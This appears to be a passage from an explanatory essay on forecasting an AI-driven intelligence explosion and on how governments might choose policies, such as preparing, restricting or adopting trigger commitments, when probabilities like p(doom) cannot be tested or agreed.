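In Cunningham and colleagues' models, even full automation may not lead to an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly or the feedback loop may run short of something it needs. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could rapidly get better at making AI software efficient without getting much better at medicine or law. Measurements inside AI companies would then show an acceleration that people elsewhere hardly noticed.

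AI companies have most of the data that would help test these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such reports.

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be faster and faster growth in efficiency while the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same. Nobody is likely to see this directly, because companies keep adding both, so anyone looking for it has to estimate how much of the growth comes from the added researchers and chips.

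### Longer tasks

Chan and colleagues write that the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. They also report tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. People can check this prediction because it specifies a finite task length and a date, but it could come true without any acceleration in AI progress.

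Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the limit of METR's present test. In one forecast, this length doubles every four months. In another, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, as it might if AI were speeding up its own development.

| Length of task, in human working time | With a constant doubling time | With shrinking doubling times |
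|---|---|---|
| 128 hours, or about three weeks | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 1,024 hours, or about six months | 24 months | 18.7 months |
| 16,384 hours, or about eight years | 40 months | 26 months |
| 16.8 million hours, or about 8,400 years | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

Under the steady forecast, AI will be able to do six-month projects within two years. If AI can do them by mid-2028, that would therefore show that progress had continued, not that it had sped up.

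When AI reaches three-week tasks, the two forecasts differ by only about five weeks. A test that could be wrong about task length by a factor of 1.5 couldn't show which forecast was right, because that error equals more than two months of progress at the steady rate. By the time AI reaches six-month tasks, the forecasts differ by more than five months, which a good test could detect. But building that test requires people who will each spend half a year on a task, and the best AI system may have changed by the time they finish.

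Even if task lengths clearly began doubling faster, the cause could be that companies had spent more on training or let each system use more computing power per task. Cunningham and colleagues note that past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth. If task lengths kept doubling faster while spending levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence for an explosion than if spending and the rate of doubling rose together.

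### How long one turn of the loop takes

Ord showed that growth can reach infinity only if the time for each improvement loop shrinks towards zero. A tenfold speed-up doesn't require this, but loop times still matter. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more, and in their calculation, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks. If every advance needed a new three-month run, each run would have to deliver about two and a half years' worth of today's progress. If runs delivered less, developers would have to make most of the gains between runs or shorten the runs.

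Chan and colleagues suggest that developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and that more efficient methods let a new model reach the same level with less training. They say there is no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Developers could help by publishing how long each system takes from the start of work until it begins to help with research on the next one.

If loop times stayed near three months and each system improved on the last by about the same amount, that would be evidence against an approaching explosion. A fall from three months to three weeks would be evidence for one, provided the gains from each loop did not shrink. Shorter loop times alone would be weak evidence, because developers might be releasing smaller updates more often.

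Experiments may limit progress more than training does. Chan and colleagues cite data from Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An artificial workforce of millions would then spend most of its time waiting for chips. Small experiments can already predict some results of much larger training runs, but they may miss what matters at the largest scale. Companies could check this by recording how often improvements that work in small trials still work in full training runs.

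Training data may also limit progress. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI systems can partly replace it by learning from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, as they do in mathematics and programming. AI research may suit this method better than biology, where testing an idea can take months in a laboratory. This difference could produce the narrow kind of acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

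Some tasks may also stay hard to automate. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found in a 2026 model that an explosion could still occur despite these tasks if the automation of research on both software and chips advanced fast enough. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow research.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

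Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis, a stronger claim than the one Chan and colleagues defend. As he defines it, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which causes a fundamental break in human history. A tenfold speed-up in AI research that lasted two years and then stopped would count as an explosion for Chan and colleagues, but it might not meet Thorstad's definition. Some of the evidence for the weaker claim therefore gives little support to the stronger one.

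Thorstad starts by arguing that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the intelligence explosion hypothesis is extraordinary because it requires very fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and fast growth often slows down. His example is world population, including von Foerster's failed formula. He thinks supporters of the hypothesis have to provide many excellent reasons to expect an explosion and have not yet done so, though he does not say that one is physically impossible.

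Growth through many orders of magnitude is not extraordinary in itself. If computer chips doubled in capability every two years between 1971 and 2014, they improved about 3-million-fold. It would be much more unusual for growth on that scale to take place within a few years, and still more unusual for it to happen in general intelligence.

Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

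Diminishing returns of this kind slow progress unless research effort keeps growing, and automation could make it grow very quickly. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how much this matters. Chips improved about 3-million-fold while the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. In Jones's model, the returns to research effort were therefore:

λ/β = log(3,000,000) / log(18) ≈ 5

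This is well above 1. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the capability of chips, it would have risen 3-million-fold instead of 18-fold, far more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas. An explosion is therefore possible even if research productivity falls. It depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast the number of researchers grows.

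The calculation attributes all progress in chips to researchers, although chip companies also needed new factories and machines. It also measures improvement in chips rather than in intelligence. Doubling every two years gives about 33-million-fold growth over fifty years, and Thorstad questions in what sense the intelligence of machines could have grown that much. If a millionfold improvement in chips makes machines only slightly better at research, the feedback could be far too weak for an explosion.

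Thorstad treats the hypothesis as testable, since he uses facts about drugs, crops and chips to argue against it. He writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he also demands extraordinary evidence for it, which implies that enough evidence would change his mind.

Suppose one reader gives an explosion a 1 per cent chance and another gives it a 30 per cent chance, and they agree that the measurements made so far favour an explosion by 3 to 1. The first should now give it about 3 per cent and the second about 56 per cent. They still disagree only because they started from different probabilities. To reach 50 per cent, the first reader would need evidence that favoured an explosion by 99 to 1. A higher share of AI-written code would be far weaker evidence than that, but several years of accelerating gains in software efficiency might be strong enough if they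 occurred at several companies that had stopped adding researchers and chips.

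## Whether untestable forecasts should be set aside in decisions

Two people may have to vote on the same law when one gives an intelligence explosion a 1 per cent chance and the other gives it 30 per cent, years before any measurement narrows their disagreement. The fact that nobody can test these probabilities yet does not mean that governments should ignore them in the meantime, though some critics think they should. A hiker may sensibly take a longer route to avoid an old rope bridge, even though he could find out for certain whether it would hold him only by walking across it.

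A critic who argues that governments should set aside a forecast because nobody can test it needs a further premise about how people should decide when they have only weak grounds for a probability. Sumpter's funding threshold was one such premise. The meaning of "set aside" also matters, because treating an event as impossible is very different from refusing to base costly laws on an estimate of its probability.

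Most of this debate is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called p(doom). This is a separate forecast, though it often depends on the claim that AI will surpass humans. The main objections to it also apply to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because both events would be unprecedented.

### Three grounds for a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

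Induction estimates a risk from similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the result might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. People have compared AI with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's AI.

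Deduction uses a reliable model, such as the one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. The growth models discussed earlier are attempts at one, but their exponents do not come from a well-tested law.

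That leaves subjective judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions does not show whom to believe about very small risks. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1 per cent. His estimate is 10,000 times too high, but it worsens his expected Brier score on that question by only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which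 forecaster is better.

This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's estimate of a tiny risk. It is less relevant to a dispute between 10 and 50 per cent, where the problem is the lack of comparable events. If there were many of them, an error of that size would soon show up.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the premise that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, people who want to restrict AI have to justify their probabilities, while their opponents do not. The premise concerns political legitimacy rather than science, and it does not stop companies from using the same forecasts. A defender of restrictions can reply that AI companies may be exposing people to a risk they never agreed to, in which case both sides bear a burden of proof.

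The two also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends forecasts of unique events more generally and argues that they can be useful for policy. She works at Metaculus, a forecasting website.

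### Numbers that nobody can correct

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes that a probability is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong. The essay begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. But no outcome can show that a 30 per cent chance of doom was wrong.

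The same is true of any single forecast of 30 per cent, which is why people score forecasters over many events. The essay accepts this but objects that there are no comparable forecasts by which to judge p(doom). It adds that estimates range from 0 to 99 per cent, and that a figure this variable is about as useful as no number.

The essay recommends testing smaller claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes AI systems deceptive, but points out that no model connects these claims to the final figure. This is its better objection, because without such a model nobody knows how much the test results should change the figure.

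The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Cosmos Institute thinks p(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk, and notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. But governments don't prepare for alien invasions, so even without a number they must have judged that pandemics deserve more attention.

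### Pascal's mugging

Another worry is that huge stakes can make even a tiny probability decide everything. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day of life to Pascal, who thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is:

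1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over his wallet because he always chooses the option with the highest expected value. If he had been a million times more doubtful, the mugger could have promised a million times as much. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few symbols can express numbers too large for any ordinary amount of doubt to offset.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to exploit a descendant of Pascal. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in counting extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, because preventing it would then always be everyone's top priority.

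One way to refuse the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can count. If nothing could be worth more than a million happy days, his offer would be worth a ten-billionth of a day. But with such a limit, someone whose world was already close to it would hardly care whether another billion people lived or died.

The mugging refutes one way of making decisions, but not every argument for precautions relies on that method. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth. If that chance is 10 per cent, the precaution saves $10 billion on average. If it is one in a million, the precaution saves only $100,000 on average, and the stakes would have to be 10,000 times larger to justify the cost. Someone who estimates the chance at 10 per cent may be badly mistaken, but he is not making the mugger's argument, so the question is what supports his estimate.

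### Doing nothing is also a choice

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that people must make predictions even when they are uncertain. The results of funding or not funding AI safety research depend partly on whether advanced AI arrives soon, so not funding it also implies a forecast.

Refusing a precaution doesn't imply an exact probability for the loss it is meant to prevent. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million. Someone who goes by average losses should refuse it only if the chance of the loss is below 1 per cent, but need not decide whether it is 0.2 or 0.7 per cent. A person may also refuse because they doubt that the precaution would work, or think the government has no right to impose it. Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that doing nothing needs a justification, but the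 justification need not be that the loss is improbable.

Defenders of precautions add that waiting for proof may be unsafe. If the only decisive test of a forecast is the event itself, a government that waits for one has in effect decided not to prepare. This is correct, but it applies equally to an alien invasion or any invented danger. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that we might be living in a simulation, and that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering outside it. Nobody could guard against every such danger, and some of the precautions would conflict.

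### Supported and bare possibilities

The same reader explained that he went on typing those letters because nothing connects them with causing deaths rather than saving lives, so the two possibilities cancel. A danger has some support if people have evidence that would be less likely if the danger weren't real, and if that evidence connects the danger with something they could do differently. Seeing frayed ropes would give the hiker a reason to avoid the bridge, but hearing someone remark that a troll might live under it would not.

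By this standard, an intelligence explosion is a supported possibility. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and better algorithms let the same chips do more. The support is limited because nobody knows whether this loop will become strong enough to cause an explosion. But people have observed parts of the mechanism and no part of an alien fleet.

Lohn (2026) puts numbers on a similar distinction in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A probability estimated from only the sides you have seen would be 1/3. A bare possibility, with no evidence either way,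 has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

A single probability can hide these differences. In one study, people worried about AI gave an existential catastrophe a 25 per cent chance and sceptics gave it 0.1 per cent. Lohn works through an example in which the probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by all the evidence for and against it. He shows that both groups could have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they had seen against it.

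| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

These groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. The worried group's 25 per cent estimate would be based on almost no evidence.

Lohn admits that experts would still have to guess these numbers, and that different ways of combining them can give strange results. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent if they leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, but only about 4 per cent if they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe. He also suggests that very high plausibilities might motivate more aggressive policies. High plausibility alone should not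 do so, because invented dangers can have it too.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. An example shows how a government might still choose its response to a possible intelligence explosion in the next ten years. It can do nothing, prepare by training inspectors and protecting AI systems from theft, or restrict AI development by law. The losses below are invented, and p is the probability of an explosion in that period.

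| Option | Loss without an explosion | Loss with an explosion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Prepare | 2 | 52 | 2 + 50p |
| Restrict | 20 | 30 | 20 + 10p |

Doing nothing has the lowest average loss if p is below 4 per cent, preparing if p is between 4 and 45 per cent, and restricting if p is above 45 per cent. People whose estimates range from 5 to 40 per cent can therefore agree to prepare without agreeing on p.

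If the estimates are 1 and 30 per cent, doing nothing is best under the first and preparing is best under the second. The government can still compare how much each wrong choice would add to its average loss. Preparing is safer, because it would add only 1.5 if the true probability is 1 per cent, while doing nothing would add 13 if the true probability is 30 per cent.

With estimates from 0 to 99 per cent, the same method narrowly favours restriction, because the most the government could lose by choosing wrongly is 20 if it restricts and 21.6 if it prepares. But if restriction cost 25 instead of 20, preparing would again be the safer choice. When people know almost nothing about the probability, the result depends on their estimates of cost, which may be just as doubtful. It also depends on which dangers they include. Because the method ignores probabilities, it treats invented dangers the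 same way as supported ones, so people have to exclude the invented ones beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the example, preparing fails this test because it costs 2 when no explosion happens. If better security also prevented enough ordinary theft to save 3, preparing would pass the test and beat doing nothing at every probability of an explosion. Such policies are worth finding first. But the test would rule out most house insurance, which usually loses money for people whose houses never burn down.

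### Measuring first

A government can also pay for better evidence before it decides. Suppose it thinks the probability of an explosion is either 1 or 59 per cent, depending on how much adding researchers speeds up AI progress when the number of chips is fixed, and it considers the two equally likely. The average is 30 per cent, so without further evidence it should prepare, with an average loss of 17. A study that costs 1 could show which probability is right. The government would then do nothing if it was 1 per cent and restrict if it was 59 per cent, and its average loss, including the study, would be about 14.5.

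Research is useful for a decision only if some result would change the decision. If the two possibilities were 10 and 40 per cent, the government would prepare in both cases, so the study would be a waste of money.

Waiting for a study can also be worse than preparing at once, because an explosion may come first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an explosion comes before the study ends, and the other numbers apply if it does not. Waiting unprepared then gives an average loss of about 23.1, compared with 20.5 for preparing at once and 19.9 for preparing at once and also doing the study. If the chance of an explosion during the study is less than about 3 per cent, waiting for the result is still the best choice.

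### Commitments with triggers

A government could prepare restrictions on AI and commit to imposing them if it observes a particular warning sign, instead of restricting AI now. The sign might be that AI software improves faster and faster at companies that have stopped adding researchers and chips.

Suppose the probability of an explosion is 30 per cent, and the sign would appear in time before 80 per cent of explosions but also in 10 per cent of cases without one. Preparing with the commitment then gives an average loss of 13.6, compared with 17 for preparing alone and 23 for restricting at once. If the sign would appear in time before only 10 per cent of explosions, making it equally likely with or without one, the average loss would rise to 17.8, and the government would do better to prepare without the commitment.

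Cosmos Institute lists similar methods that institutions already use, such as setting thresholds for observable harms, starting with cheap, reversible steps, and requiring milestones before spending more. A trigger agreed in advance could be especially useful in a fast intelligence explosion, because a government that began debating restrictions only after the warning sign appeared might finish too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse.

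A sign that triggers legal restrictions has to be checkable, but an easy check may measure the wrong thing. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy. If a law used those exams as its trigger, restrictions could come into force while AI was still of little use in AI research.
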